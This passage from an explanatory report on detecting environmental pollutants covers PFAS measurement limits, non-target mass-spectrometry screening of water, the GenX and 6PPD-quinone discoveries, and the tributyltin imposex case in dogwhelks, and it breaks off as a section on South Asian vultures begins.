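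The forty-year figure is too simple because it is roughly the gap between two different findings, one in the 1970 document and the other from a court-mandated panel that began linking PFOA to human disease in 2011. By the paper's account, journals were publishing animal studies that showed liver damage in the 1980s, and 3M's medical director published on fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980. The 39 documents also came from a lawyer who had sued DuPont, so they may be selective. *Nessel targets 3M as documents indicate firm knew of PFAS harms* reported a similar complaint from 3M, which said the files released in the Minnesota case tell an "incomplete and misleading story". Selecting documents can exaggerate how much a company worried, but it can't account for a dated laboratory match.

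### What a clean result can mean

In the 1970s Taves and Guy had one more piece of evidence that turned out to be weaker than it looked. They found no organic fluorine in the blood of eleven kinds of animal, including horses, cows and chickens, and took this as a sign that the source was something people used. Their method could not detect less than about 0.3 micromoles of fluoride per litre. A PFOS molecule has 17 fluorine atoms and a mass of about 500, so if ashing frees a fraction *f* of the fluorine, the lowest detectable concentration of PFOS is

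C = (0.3 × 500) / (17 × *f*) ≈ 9 / *f* nanograms per millilitre

Guy and colleagues measured an *f* of only 0.21 for PFOA. If PFOS behaved similarly, an animal could carry about 40 nanograms per millilitre and still appear uncontaminated, as all the Midway albatrosses would have. In the late 1990s Hansen found PFOS in chickens, rabbits, cows and a colleague's horse.

The old methods also produced a trend that was probably false. Guy and colleagues reworked figures from 1960 and 1969 and calculated that organic fluorine in blood might have fallen from more than 7 micromoles per litre to 1.35, but they warned that the methods could explain the difference. 3M's production was growing over those years. Crawford's memo cited the same early measurements as a reason to doubt that Scotchgard was the source, since they seemed to predate its widespread use.

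A result of "not detected" is therefore of little use without the detection limit and a list of what the extraction would have lost. The wildlife survey also found no measurable PFOS in Weddell seals from the Antarctic, but the detection limit for those samples was 35 nanograms per gram, so the seals may have contained PFOS below that level.

One partial remedy is to measure the total as well as the parts. If Fₜ is all the organic fluorine in a sample, and each known compound has concentration Cᵢ and consists of fluorine by a fraction wᵢ of its weight, then the unexplained remainder is

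U = Fₜ − (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ)

PFOS is 65 per cent fluorine, so the 33 nanograms of PFOS in Hansen's draft contain about 22 nanograms of fluorine. Her four compounds together contained 31 nanograms of fluorine, close to the total of 26 that Guy's team had measured more than twenty years earlier, which suggests that they accounted for most of the fluorine. The agreement may be partly luck, because the samples came from different people in different decades and Guy's ashing missed most of the fluorine in PFOA. Hansen and colleagues recommended measuring both total fluorine and the individual compounds in the same blood. Chemists found replacements such as GenX by screening. When manufacturers switch to these replacements, a laboratory that tests only for PFOS and PFOA will report falling contamination whether or not the total is falling.

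## Searching without a list: non-target screening

Testing water only for PFOS and PFOA is an example of *target analysis*. Chemists choose the compounds in advance, buy a pure sample of each (a *reference standard*), and set up the extraction and the instrument to suit them. The method is sensitive and gives the reliable concentrations a regulator needs to enforce a limit.

*Suspect screening* also starts from a list, but the list can be much longer because it needs only names and formulas, not standards. The chemist records everything the instrument can detect and looks for masses that match the list. In *non-target screening* the chemist starts from the signals and tries to identify them, including those that match nothing on any list, as Jensen did by hand for PCBs.

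A target list can miss many of the compounds in a sample. *Enhancing the Detectable Chemical Space in an Effluent-Dominated Stream* compared targeted analysis with non-target screening in an American stream fed mostly by treated sewage. In the effluent, targeted analysis measured 93 of the 154 drugs, pesticides and PFAS on its list, while screening found 2,045 suspected compounds.

Most chemicals in commerce have no routine test. Qiu, Gago-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the Discovery of Emerging Contaminants*, count more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use around the world. Chemists have looked for only 19,776 substances in the environment, about 6 per cent of that number. Many chemicals have no commercial reference standard, and some registered products are polymers or variable mixtures with no single molecule to test for. Other compounds form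 only after a product is in use, so they appear on no register. Chemists have reported more than 1,000 by-products of disinfecting drinking water, yet about 70 per cent of the halogenated by-products in chlorinated water remain unidentified. Chemists estimated that share by measuring the total and subtracting the known compounds, as they do for organic fluorine.

### From a tap to a list of signals

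Bright, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Chemical and Toxicity Screening of Tap Drinking Water across Western Oregon*, screened water from 12 public supplies and one brand of bottled water. One tap was at Ellmaker, a roadside stop with a car park, a septic system and its own well, whose water is treated only with chlorine.

The team let each tap run for 30 seconds, filled one-litre bottles, returned about two days later for more, and mixed the two collections. They also filled bottles with purified laboratory water as blanks and put them through every later step alongside the samples.

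Pollutants in tap water are usually too dilute to detect directly, so the team passed a litre of each sample through a solid that holds on to dissolved chemicals, then washed the chemicals off into one millilitre of liquid. This concentrated them a thousandfold. To catch very water-soluble compounds, the team also evaporated ten millilitres of each sample down to 0.4. A liquid chromatograph separated the compounds in each extract, and an electrospray gave them an electric charge, much as in Hansen's method for PFOS.

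The mass spectrometer had high resolution. Jensen had worked with masses in whole units, but high-resolution instruments measure an ion's mass to within about five parts per million, according to *NORMAN guidance on suspect and non-target screening in environmental monitoring* (Hollender, Schymanski and colleagues, 2023). NORMAN is a European network of laboratories and authorities concerned with newly recognised pollutants. The instrument also breaks some of the ions apart and measures the masses of the fragments.

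Software then looks for masses whose signal rises and falls as a compound leaves the column, a step called *peak picking*. Each peak it finds is a *feature*, with a mass, a retention time and an intensity. One compound can produce several features, for example when some of its molecules pick up a sodium ion instead of a hydrogen ion.

The next step is blank subtraction, for which Bright and colleagues used a cutoff of three times the intensity in the blanks. Hollender and colleagues explain why such care is necessary. Insect repellent can be half diethyltoluamide, and a water sample typically contains a million to a billion times less of it, so a trace on someone's hand can ruin the result. AUE BS (2023), the environment office of the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, explains its use of blanks with a weekly sample of Rhine water from October 1999 that contained one microgram of cocaine per litre.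 In a river that size, this would have meant 700 kilograms flowing past in a week. The next week's figure was 60 kilograms. The office compares the case to the "Phantom of Heilbronn", a supposed serial criminal whose DNA turned out to come from contaminated cotton swabs.

After these steps, the Oregon team had just over 3,100 features.

### From a mass to a molecule

Suppose that one feature has a mass of 299.1760. In water samples, electrospray often adds a proton, which weighs 1.0073, to each molecule. The chemist's software tries combinations of atoms and calculates how far each one is from the measurement:

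error = (measured − calculated) / calculated × 1,000,000 parts per million

For C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, the calculated mass of the molecule is

18 × 12 + 22 × 1.007825 + 2 × 14.003074 + 2 × 15.994915 = 298.1681

Adding the proton gives 299.1754, so the error is 0.0006 / 299.1754 × 1,000,000, or about 2 parts per million. The table compares that chemical formula with three others. Its last two columns give the expected heights of the lines one and two mass units above the main line, which come from molecules containing heavier isotopes.

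| Formula | Calculated mass with proton | Error (parts per million) | Line at +1 | Line at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂ | 299.1754 | +2 | 20% | 2% |
| C₁₁H₂₂N₈S | 299.1761 | −0.3 | 16% | 6% |
| C₁₄H₁₈N₈ | 299.1727 | +11 | 18% | 2% |
| C₂₃H₂₂ | 299.1794 | −11 | 25% | 3% |

An instrument that weighed only to the nearest unit could not tell these formulas apart. A tolerance of five parts per million rules out the last two, but the formula with sulphur still fits slightly better than C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂. Isotopes can help distinguish them because about 4 per cent of sulphur atoms are two units heavier than the rest, so a molecule with sulphur should have a taller line at +2. If the measured lines at +1 and +2 are 20 and 2 per cent, the formula is probably C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂.

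Many different molecules can share that formula. To choose among them, the chemist compares the fragments with spectra in public libraries such as MassBank. In the Oregon study, 245 features matched a library entry. The team predicted how long each proposed compound should take to pass through the column and discarded matches that didn't fit the prediction. This test and checks on mass error and signal strength left 52 features.

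The final test is to buy the compound and run it through the same instrument. Bright and colleagues bought standards for 30 candidates, chosen partly for their likely toxicity, and confirmed 13. At Ellmaker they found saccharin, the banned sweetener cyclamate, and an estimated 1,330 nanograms per litre of a compound that forms from a chemical used in making tyres. They concluded that road runoff and wastewater were affecting the supply.

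### How certain is an identification?

*Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scale that most environmental chemists now use to report their confidence in a compound's identification.

| Level | What the chemist has established |
|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass, and nothing more |
| 4 | One clear molecular formula |
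| 3 | One or more possible structures |
| 2b | A probable structure, from fragments or other diagnostic evidence |
| 2a | A probable structure, from a match with a library spectrum |
| 1 | A structure confirmed with a reference standard |

Qiu and colleagues estimate that at most a few per cent of features reach Level 1. In Oregon, 13 out of 3,100 did, or 0.4 per cent. *Evaluation of Three Sample Preparation Methods for LC-HRMS Suspect Screening of Contaminants* describes a test on treated wastewater in which each method gave between 1,015 and 2,012 features. The test confirmed 22 compounds, or about 1 per cent.

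Some studies appear to do much better. *Dispersive micro-solid-phase extraction coupled to UHPLC-Q-TOF-MS and UHPLC-QqQ-MS*, a search for drugs in wastewater, reports 29 per cent at Level 1, but that is a share of only the 35 compounds left after filtering about 600 candidates per sample. *Non-Targeted PFAS Suspect Screening and Quantification of Drinking Water Samples*, from the Cape Fear River basin in North Carolina, includes its least certain matches in the count.

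| Study | What it counted | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in wastewater | 35 compounds | 29% | 34% | 14% | 23% | None |
| Treated wastewater | 119 compounds | 18% | 82% | None | None | None |
| Cape Fear drinking water | 65 PFAS-related features | 8% | 6% | 9% | 9% | 68% |

A high share at Level 1 may therefore mean only that a team dropped the difficult signals before it started counting.

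### Daily screening on the Rhine

Chemists can sometimes tell that a signal matters before they identify it. The Rhine monitoring station at Weil am Rhein, just downstream of Basel, takes a 24-hour mixed sample every day. The station's *Bericht 2020 & 2021* explains that staff measure more than 400 listed pollutants and also compare the unknown signals with those of previous days. If something new appears, they warn waterworks downstream, which can stop taking in river water. According to AUE BS, the station's laboratory was the first in the world to run a high-resolution screen daily.

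Comparing samples with those from earlier days largely settles which substances to look at first. The river contains thousands of unknown substances at any time, but few of them rise sharply in concentration overnight. In 2014 the station documented ten major spills of previously undetected compounds, totalling about 25 tonnes. At a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second, one microgram per litre is about 86 kilograms a day, so a spill of several tonnes can show up as only a trace in a sample.

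Steady discharges are harder to spot this way because they cause no sudden rise in concentration. Screening of the Rhine has nevertheless revealed one such group, the quaternary phosphonium compounds. Factories had been releasing tonnes of them a year for at least a decade. The compounds were exempt from the European Union's chemicals register because factories use them as intermediates. Later tests showed that they were toxic to cells and that some could damage DNA.

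Of the cases so far, this one best supports surveillance monitoring. The chemists found unlisted pollutants because they were looking for them, with a daily baseline and staff whose job was to follow up odd signals. Jensen had asked for something similar in 1972. Still, most alarms on the river concern familiar substances. The ICPR, the international commission for the protection of the Rhine, recorded 32 events in 2024, three of which involved an unknown substance, as did two of the 20 events in 2025.

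### GenX in the Cape Fear River

GenX replaced PFOA in the manufacture of fluorinated plastics. Chemists led by Mark Strynar at the EPA discovered it in the Cape Fear River by comparing water from different places instead of different days. They sampled North Carolina rivers with a history of PFAS contamination and looked for features that appeared only where an industrial source discharged into the water.

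They also used fluorine's mass to identify likely compounds. A fluorine atom weighs 18.9984, slightly less than a whole number, whereas a hydrogen atom weighs slightly more than one. Molecules with a lot of fluorine and little hydrogen therefore tend to have masses just below a whole number. The GenX ion, for example, weighs 328.968. Related compounds often differ by one or more CF₂ units, each weighing 49.9968, so a series of features with that spacing suggests a fluorinated family. In 2015 the team reported 12 such compounds that had not been known as pollutants.

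The chemists had some expectations, since they chose a river they already suspected and looked for fluorine, but no target test would have found these compounds. *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS*, a review, dates the plant's contamination of the river to 1980, which would mean a 35-year delay in detection.

The response took another two years to begin. *Targeted Biomonitoring for GenX and Other Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (Pritchett, Rinsky et al., 2019) reports that local health departments asked the state for guidance in June 2017. The following year, officials tested 30 residents whose private wells contained an average of 680 parts per trillion of GenX, and detected none in their blood or urine. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, a review of American regulation, notes that all 30 mainly drank bottled water. Researchers also did not detect GenX in the blood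 of 344 people in Wilmington, which takes its water from the river. GenX leaves the body much faster than PFOS does, so a negative blood test is weak evidence of what someone drank a year earlier.

The EPA later set a drinking-water limit for GenX of 10 nanograms per litre, as *Residential Garden Produce Harvested Near a Fluorochemical Manufacturer in North Carolina* records. In 2025 the agency said it intended to withdraw this limit and others.

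### Following the toxicity: 6PPD-quinone

Coho salmon returning to spawn in urban streams in the American Pacific Northwest were dying after rainstorms decades before anyone identified the chemical responsible. *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon* dates the first systematic observations to the 1990s, in streams where the habitat had been restored for fish. In the worst of these streams, more than 90 per cent of the returning adults could die in a year.

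Researchers first linked the deaths to traffic, then found that water in which tyre particles had soaked killed coho but not the closely related chum salmon. Tyre water contains many compounds, however, and a list of them does not show which one is lethal. A team led by Zhenyu Tian next used *effect-directed analysis*, separating the toxic water into fractions with different chemical properties and exposing young coho to each. They kept the fraction that killed the fish and separated it again, which left fewer compounds to identify by high-resolution mass spectrometry.

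The main remaining compound had the formula C₁₈H₂₂N₂O₂, as in the worked example. It did not match any known tyre ingredient. Manufacturers add a preservative called 6PPD (C₁₈H₂₄N₂) to tyres, and replacing two of its hydrogen atoms with two oxygen atoms gives the unknown compound's formula. 6PPD protects rubber by reacting with ozone in the air. When the chemists reacted it with ozone themselves, they obtained the same compound, 6PPD-quinone. They published the result in 2020, about 25 years after the surveys began.

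The first estimate of the concentration that kills half the fish was 0.79 micrograms per litre. The team revised it to 0.095 once a commercial standard and better methods were available, according to *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon*. A standard is evidently important for measuring a compound as well as identifying it. *Uptake and Biotransformation of the Tire Rubber-derived Contaminants 6-PPD and 6-PPD Quinone* reports concentrations of up to 2.3 micrograms per litre in road runoff on the US West Coast and 0.42 in nearby streams, both well above the revised lethal level.

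Screening alone would probably not have singled out 6PPD-quinone. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* reports that zebrafish and fathead minnows, which regulators commonly use in toxicity tests, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to it than coho. A laboratory could have found the compound in runoff, tested it on zebrafish and stopped investigating it.

### Searching old spectra

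A high-resolution instrument records far more than anyone looks at, so chemists can search old files for a newly suspected compound. They calculate the compound's exact mass, look for that mass at roughly the right retention time, and compare any recorded fragments with those of the compound. Alygizakis, Samanipour and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Potential of a Global Emerging Contaminant Early Warning Network*, proposed doing this across laboratories around the world.

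Germany has built a digital archive for non-target screening, which the German Environment Agency describes in *Online portal “Non-target screening for the environmental monitoring of the future”* (2025). The agency argues that comparisons across many places and years are possible only with such an archive. *Deciphering the Estrogenic Activity of Aqueous Leachates from Elastomers by Effect-Directed Analysis* (2025) linked a compound from rubber to hormone-like activity, then used the archive to look for it straight away in river measurements that German states had already made.

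Unlike frozen mussels or leaves, a data file doesn't run out, and any number of people can search it at once. But if the original extraction lost a compound, no later search will recover it. Fragments can be missing too, because many instruments break up only the ions with the strongest signals at the time. A stored physical sample can be extracted and analysed anew with a better method. *Identification of contaminants of emerging concern through temporal trend analysis* (2026) used stored samples, screening Rhine sediment particles that the German Environmental Specimen Bank had collected from 2005 to 2022. It identified 332 compounds with varying confidence, but only 3 per cent had the library match needed for Level 2a confidence.

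### What screening misses

Even without a list, every screening method favours some compounds in practice, because a molecule has to survive extraction, pass through the column and take an electric charge to be detected. Hollender and colleagues warn that general methods are usually unsuitable for the weedkiller glyphosate, the smallest PFAS and some large, oily molecules. General methods are also less sensitive than dedicated tests, which matters for steroid hormones and pyrethroid insecticides because these can do harm at very low concentrations.

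Ionisation also distorts the measured amounts. Two compounds at the same concentration can give signals of very different strength, so the tallest peak may not come from the most abundant pollutant or the most dangerous one.

False identifications are common. Bright and colleagues tested 30 candidates against standards and did not confirm 17 of them, although the list included some weak candidates. Molecules with the same formula can break into the same fragments. In the study of treated wastewater, chemists could not tell whether one signal came from 2-aminophenol, nicotinyl alcohol or a third compound with the same formula.

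The number of features is also a problem. *Identification of Novel PFAS Transformation Products in AFFF-Impacted Surface and Groundwater* (2026) began with 39,680 features in water contaminated by firefighting foam. Removing those below the detection limit left 5,038, and a filter for the compact shape of fluorinated molecules cut these to 261. The chemists checked the remaining features by hand and grouped them into 69 PFAS. But the filter keeps only molecules with more than five fluorine atoms, so it would discard trifluoroacetic acid, which has three. Any such filter makes the work manageable by limiting in advance which kinds of unexpected chemicals the screening can find.

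Even a confirmed compound may be harmless at the level found. Bright and colleagues exposed zebrafish embryos to eight of their chemicals and 13 mixtures. One compound from liquorice root, 18β-glycyrrhetinic acid, caused deformities, as did a mixture of two plastic-related chemicals. These tests help researchers decide what to study next by showing what the compounds can do at some concentration, but they don't show that the tap water harms anyone. Given the coho case, zebrafish that stay healthy are also only weak evidence that a chemical is safe.

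### Machine learning and regulation

Much of the recent work tries to automate identification. Qiu and colleagues describe a neural network trained first on millions of unidentified spectra and then on known compounds, which gets around the shortage of labelled examples. Other programs propose structures that aren't in any database. *RÜS Data 3.0*, a project at the Swiss water research institute Eawag, applies AI to the unknown signals from the Rhine station.

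Such tools should shorten the search considerably, but a proposed structure still needs a standard to reach Level 1. Charbonnet, McDonough and colleagues note that few standards exist for PFAS, and they developed a separate confidence scale for these chemicals. Qiu and colleagues add that regulators are reluctant to rely on models whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Alygizakis and colleagues (2023) propose a more modest use of machine learning, which is to score the evidence for each identification so that two laboratories with the same data would report the same confidence. Chemists often judge this evidence by hand, which is slow and hard to reproduce.

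The NORMAN network has done much to make results comparable. *The NORMAN Suspect List Exchange (NORMAN-SLE)* reports that the network's shared suspect lists covered more than 100,000 substances by May 2022. In *Beyond target chemicals*, Dulio, Alygizakis and colleagues updated the network's scheme for ranking pollutants so that it can use screening data with only approximate concentrations. However, according to the network's 2023 guidance, no standard procedure is possible yet because the methods and questions vary too much.

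For now, regulators can most easily use screening to choose compounds for target tests. Screening already has a more direct role on the Rhine, where the ICPR ran a shared system as a pilot project from 2021 to 2024. The partners have agreed to continue it until at least 2029, with more stations. Their laboratories use a common method and database, so a chemist who finds an unknown signal at one station can check whether it has appeared at another.

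## Animals that show harm first: tributyltin and marine snails

Chemical screening finds substances but does not show whether they do harm. In *effect-based monitoring*, biologists look for damage in living things and then search for its cause. They often rely on a *sentinel organism*, a species whose visible response reveals a hazard before anyone recognises it elsewhere. Coho salmon were an unplanned sentinel for the tyre chemical 6PPD-quinone. The European Environment Agency points out that harm to wildlife can also warn of hazards to people.

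Monitoring animals for harm does not require knowing which chemicals to look for. Animals take up whatever is in the water over months or years, and a deformed animal is evidence of harm even if no laboratory can yet measure the chemical responsible. A deformity rarely points to one chemical, but in a group of sea snails it pointed to tributyltin, a poison in boat paint.

### The paint and the first observations

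Barnacles, weed and slime slow ships. According to the European Environment Agency's *Emerging lessons from ecosystems*, a one-millimetre layer of slime can cut a ship's speed by 15 per cent. Paint makers therefore add poisons to hull paint. Tributyltin (TBT), a tin atom with three four-carbon chains attached, was cheap and worked better than copper. Manufacturers began using it in the 1960s, and by the end of the 1970s it had a large share of the market.

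In 1970 the zoologist S. J. M. Blaber reported that many female dogwhelks in Plymouth Sound, in south-west England, had grown a penis. Dogwhelks (*Nucella lapillus*) are common snails of North Atlantic rocky shores. On the shore in front of Plymouth's marine laboratory, 75 to 100 per cent of females had a penis, compared with 20 to 38 per cent at Rum Bay, about two kilometres away. The following year B. S. Smith described the same condition in American mud snails near harbours on the US east coast and named it *imposex*.

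Smith identified the cause about ten years later. He exposed mud snails to substances found around marinas, including detergent, disinfectant, leaded petrol, exhaust and paints. Only TBT compounds and paints containing them produced imposex.

*Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, Santillo, Johnston and Langston's chapter in the agency's first volume of case studies, attributes the delay to the chemical methods of the 1970s. That can't be the whole explanation, because Smith's test did not depend on measuring traces of TBT in seawater. Blaber had already seen that imposex was more common near the harbour, so someone could have tried the same experiment years earlier. The experiment may not have seemed urgent, since Smith found no sign that imposex stopped mud snails from breeding.

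### Oysters in Arcachon Bay

Until the mid-1970s, farmers in Arcachon Bay, on the French Atlantic coast, produced 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of oysters a year. The number of leisure craft in the bay doubled to 15,000 by the early 1980s.

In 1970, biologists saw imposex there in a snail called the oyster drill, which soon almost disappeared from the bay. The farmers considered the snail a pest because it eats oysters. Santillo and colleagues think that if the damage had stopped there, little or nothing would have been done.

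In the summer of 1976 the oysters spawned normally but few larvae survived, and reproduction kept failing into the 1980s. Adult oysters grew thick, misshapen shells, some of them ball-shaped, and nobody would buy them. Production fell to 3,000 tonnes in 1981. The European Environment Agency puts the total loss at $147 million.

In 1982, France banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres long, four years before chemists published a reliable survey of TBT in the bay's water. The snails had shown the effect six years before the oysters failed, but the government acted to save the oyster industry.

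### The Plymouth surveys and experiments

In the mid-1980s a team from the Plymouth laboratory returned to Blaber's shores and surveyed more than 80 sites around south-west England. In *The Decline of the Gastropod Nucella lapillus Around South-West England*, Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues (1986) reported imposex in every population, most severely near harbours and marinas. Nearly every female on the south coast had a penis, so the percentage of affected females no longer distinguished one site from another. The team instead measured the bulk of the female penis as a percentage of the male's. From Blaber's figures, they estimated that this had earlier been less than 5% at the laboratory and less than 0.1% at Rum Bay. By 1985 it was 67% at the laboratory and 48% at Rum Bay.

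They also found four preserved female dogwhelks that a biologist named Moore had moved to an island in Plymouth Sound for nine months in 1935–36. None had any trace of a penis. The island's dogwhelks now scored 55.

The team then measured metals in the snails' tissues. Arsenic, cadmium, copper, lead, silver and zinc showed no relation to imposex, but tin did. An American study had suspected copper and possibly zinc in 1984, after failing to detect tin in affected dogwhelks. Its method could not detect less than 0.5 micrograms of tin per gram of dry tissue. For the English snails, Bryan and colleagues fitted the line

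tin = 0.00747 × imposex + 0.039

which reaches 0.5 micrograms only when imposex is about 62. If American dogwhelks followed the same line, females could have grown organs more than half the bulk of the males' and still seemed free of tin.

Experiments made the case much stronger. The team moved over 300 nearly normal dogwhelks to a shore beside a Plymouth marina, where imposex increased as tin built up in their tissues. In a laboratory tank, water containing 20 nanograms of tin per litre, leached from a commercial TBT paint, raised imposex from 2 to 41 in 120 days, compared with 5 in a tank without the paint. The team also painted the shells of snails on a clean shore. Two TBT paints raised imposex from 1.6 to about 60 in 118 days, while ordinary yacht enamel had no effect. These snails had never left the clean shore, so sewage and other conditions common to harbours could not have caused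 the increase.

Unlike Smith's mud snails, the dogwhelks were disappearing. In the early 1970s, a researcher named Crothers had collected 100 at each of three sites in the Fal estuary. In 1985, two searches of the same sites yielded 20 in total. Numbers had fallen along at least 100 kilometres of coast, and most of the survivors were old. Young dogwhelks hatch from capsules fixed to the rock and don't drift as larvae, so few arrive from elsewhere to replenish a population that has stopped breeding. This made the failure to breed easier to see than in a species with drifting larvae.

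### Turning a deformity into a measurement

Gibbs, Bryan and colleagues (1987), in *The Use of the Dog-Whelk, Nucella lapillus, as an Indicator of Tributyltin*, set out two ways of scoring imposex. The first is the comparison of bulk, which they called the relative penis size index:

RPS = 100 × (mean female length)³ / (mean male length)³

At one site near Plymouth, the averages were 3.69 and 4.33 millimetres, giving an index of 62. A second person measured the same snails and got 64. The work needs little more than a low-power microscope and graph paper.

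This index doesn't show whether a female can still breed. That depends mainly on the vas deferens, a sperm duct that grows along with the penis and can eventually block the opening through which she lays her eggs. The second method therefore gives each female a stage from 0 to 6.

| Stage | What the examiner sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | A normal female |
| 1 | The duct starts to form near the genital opening |
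| 2 | A ridge appears where the penis will grow |
| 3 | A small penis, with a second section of duct growing from its base |
| 4 | The two sections have joined, and the penis approaches male size |
| 5 | Duct tissue has overgrown the genital opening |
| 6 | Egg capsules are trapped inside the female |

Females at stages 5 and 6 are sterile. The vas deferens sequence index is the average stage of the females at a site, and a value above 4 means that some of them are sterile.

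Gibbs and colleagues compared these scores with TBT concentrations in the water. The table combines their results with other measurements, all in nanograms of tin per litre. One nanogram of tin corresponds to about 2.4 nanograms of TBT.

| Tin (ng per litre) | Effect or measurement |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | Imposex begins |
| 1–2 | Some females are sterile |
| 4 | About half of females are sterile |
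| 7–10 | No breeding |
| 8 | British target for seawater, 1985 |
| 11–18 | Lower Dart estuary, Devon, 1985 |
| Under 40 | Result of a 1984 survey of the Dart, which could give no exact figure |
| 900 | Arcachon Bay, 1983 |

The dogwhelks were responding to about one-fortieth of the lowest concentration that the 1984 survey could measure. The British target did not protect them, since they could not breed in water that only just met it. Officials had relied on short-term tests, which mostly measured whether animals died and suggested that TBT did no harm below the microgram range.

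Imposex is a useful measure of TBT pollution because it is specific to TBT and permanent. Smith's tests and the comparison of metals showed its specificity, which spared biologists much of the work usually needed to identify a cause. Its permanence helps because TBT in the water rises in spring, when owners launch newly painted boats, and falls in winter, so a single water sample may be misleading. An adult dogwhelk lives for six years or more and keeps whatever imposex it has developed, so biologists have to examine young females to detect a recent change.

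Dogwhelks are so sensitive that even the control snails were affected in one laboratory experiment. Gibbs and colleagues reared young dogwhelks for a year, and the seawater in the "control" tank, taken from Plymouth Sound, contained about 1.5 nanograms of tin per litre. Those snails reached an index of 64, compared with 96 in the tank with added TBT and 5 among wild snails of the same size from a clean beach. Without the wild snails for comparison, the team would have badly underestimated TBT's effect.

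Other species are less sensitive. *Populations Collapses in Marine Invertebrates Due to Endocrine Disruption* reports that at 2 nanograms of tin per litre, the four most sensitive of the snails compared develop imposex, while two species of *Hinia* do not. A survey using *Hinia* could have found nothing wrong.

### How TBT causes imposex

Biologists used imposex to measure TBT long before they understood how TBT caused it. In 2001, Santillo and colleagues attributed imposex to interference with steroid hormones. *Consecutive sexual maturation observed in a rock shell population* notes more recent doubts about whether snails have sex steroids like those of vertebrates.

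According to *RXR Expression in Marine Gastropods with Different Sensitivity to Imposex Development*, the most widely accepted explanation now involves the retinoid X receptor (RXR), a protein in the cell nucleus that helps switch genes on when the right molecule binds to it. *Retinoid-X receptor action and disruption in development* (Mengeling and Furlow, 2026) describes it as one of the oldest receptors of its kind, found in most branches of the animal kingdom. RXR is activated by 9-cis retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A, and injecting snails with this acid also produces imposex. TBT therefore seems to imitate a natural signal. In principle, another pollutant that activates RXR could do the same, but field biologists have had little reason to suspect one.

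### From the first report to a worldwide ban

| Year | Restriction | Years after Blaber's report | Years after Smith identified TBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | France bans TBT paint on boats under 25 metres | 12 | 1 |
| 1985 | Britain limits the TBT content of paints | 15 | 4 |
| 1987 | Britain bans retail sale for boats under 25 metres and for fish cages | 17 | 6 |
| 2001 | Countries adopt an international convention | 31 | 20 |
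| 2008 | The convention comes into force | 38 | 27 |

Most of the delay before the worldwide ban came after scientists knew the cause. Governments had exempted large ships from the early bans, arguing that these ships spend most of their time far from shore. As late as 1994, the marine environment committee of the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping body, decided that no further controls were needed. That same year, researchers reported imposex in whelks from the open North Sea and found more of it where shipping was heavier. Santillo and colleagues consider this evidence important in the campaign for a global ban, which the committee accepted in principle in 1997.

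None of the restrictions on tributyltin seems to have been precautionary, because each followed well-documented damage. France did, however, act before anyone had mapped the contamination.

### Recovery

British scientists used the same scoring method to check whether the bans worked. *Imposex in the dogwhelk (Nucella lapillus)* (Nicolaus and Barry, 2015) covers six surveys of England and Wales. It groups sites by average imposex stage into classes A (below 0.3), B (below 2), C (below 4) and D (4 to 5), with further classes for populations that cannot breed or have vanished.

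| Year | Sites | A | B | C | D or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 14 | 0% | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| 1997 | 72 | 0% | 29% | 53% | 18% |
| 2004 | 48 | 6% | 27% | 67% | 0% |
| 2007 | 86 | 16% | 49% | 35% | 0% |
| 2010 | 77 | 43% | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| 2014 | 18 | 17% | 72% | 11% | 0% |

The share of class A sites was smaller in 2014 because that survey concentrated on places with a record of problems. A fairer comparison uses the 56 sites sampled in both 1997 and 2010, where the average stage fell from 2.89 to 0.42. Over the whole period from 1997, imposex declined significantly at 65 of 88 sites and rose significantly at one. Dogwhelks had also returned to Portland Bill, where they had died out by 1997.

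A few places remained badly affected, probably because old TBT was leaching from the mud. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* reports that many harbours and docks around the world are still heavily contaminated. In 2013 the European Environment Agency noted that TBT levels in Asia were still rising.

Paint makers replaced TBT on small boats partly with weedkillers such as Irgarol 1051. In the early 1990s, chemists found up to 1,700 nanograms of Irgarol per litre along the French Riviera while surveying farm herbicides, which need the same analysis. Dogwhelks are good indicators of TBT because they respond to it specifically, but this also makes them poor indicators of its replacements. Irgarol mainly harms algae and other plant life, so healthy dogwhelks are no evidence that it is safe.

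### What the baselines contributed

Santillo and colleagues say people took so long to see how far the problem extended because chemical methods were not sensitive enough and most regions had no baseline data on species without commercial value. They think the lack of baseline data could have been avoided, and that the data from south-west England were invaluable for detecting the damage early.

The Plymouth evidence partly supports the case for long-term monitoring. Its baselines were Blaber's percentages, Moore's preserved snails and collections from the 1960s and 1970s, all of which individual researchers had produced for their own studies rather than for a surveillance programme. The first detection did not require a long record, because Blaber only had to know what a normal female looks like. The old collections became important in the 1980s, when they showed that imposex had increased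 along with TBT use and that dogwhelks had vanished from shores where they used to be common.

*Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* argues that people usually notice chemical harm only when it is severe and affects conspicuous or valued species, while other species could disappear unnoticed. Dogwhelks are neither rare nor valuable, but some of the worst-affected snails lived directly below the windows of a marine laboratory.

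## From decline to cause: the collapse of South Asia's vultures

Biologists could use imposex to measure tributyltin because little else causes it, but a falling count of birds can have many causes. Ornithologists had shown by 2000 that India's vultures were disappearing, but nobody identified the reason until 2003, when it was found to be a painkiller that vets gave to cattle.

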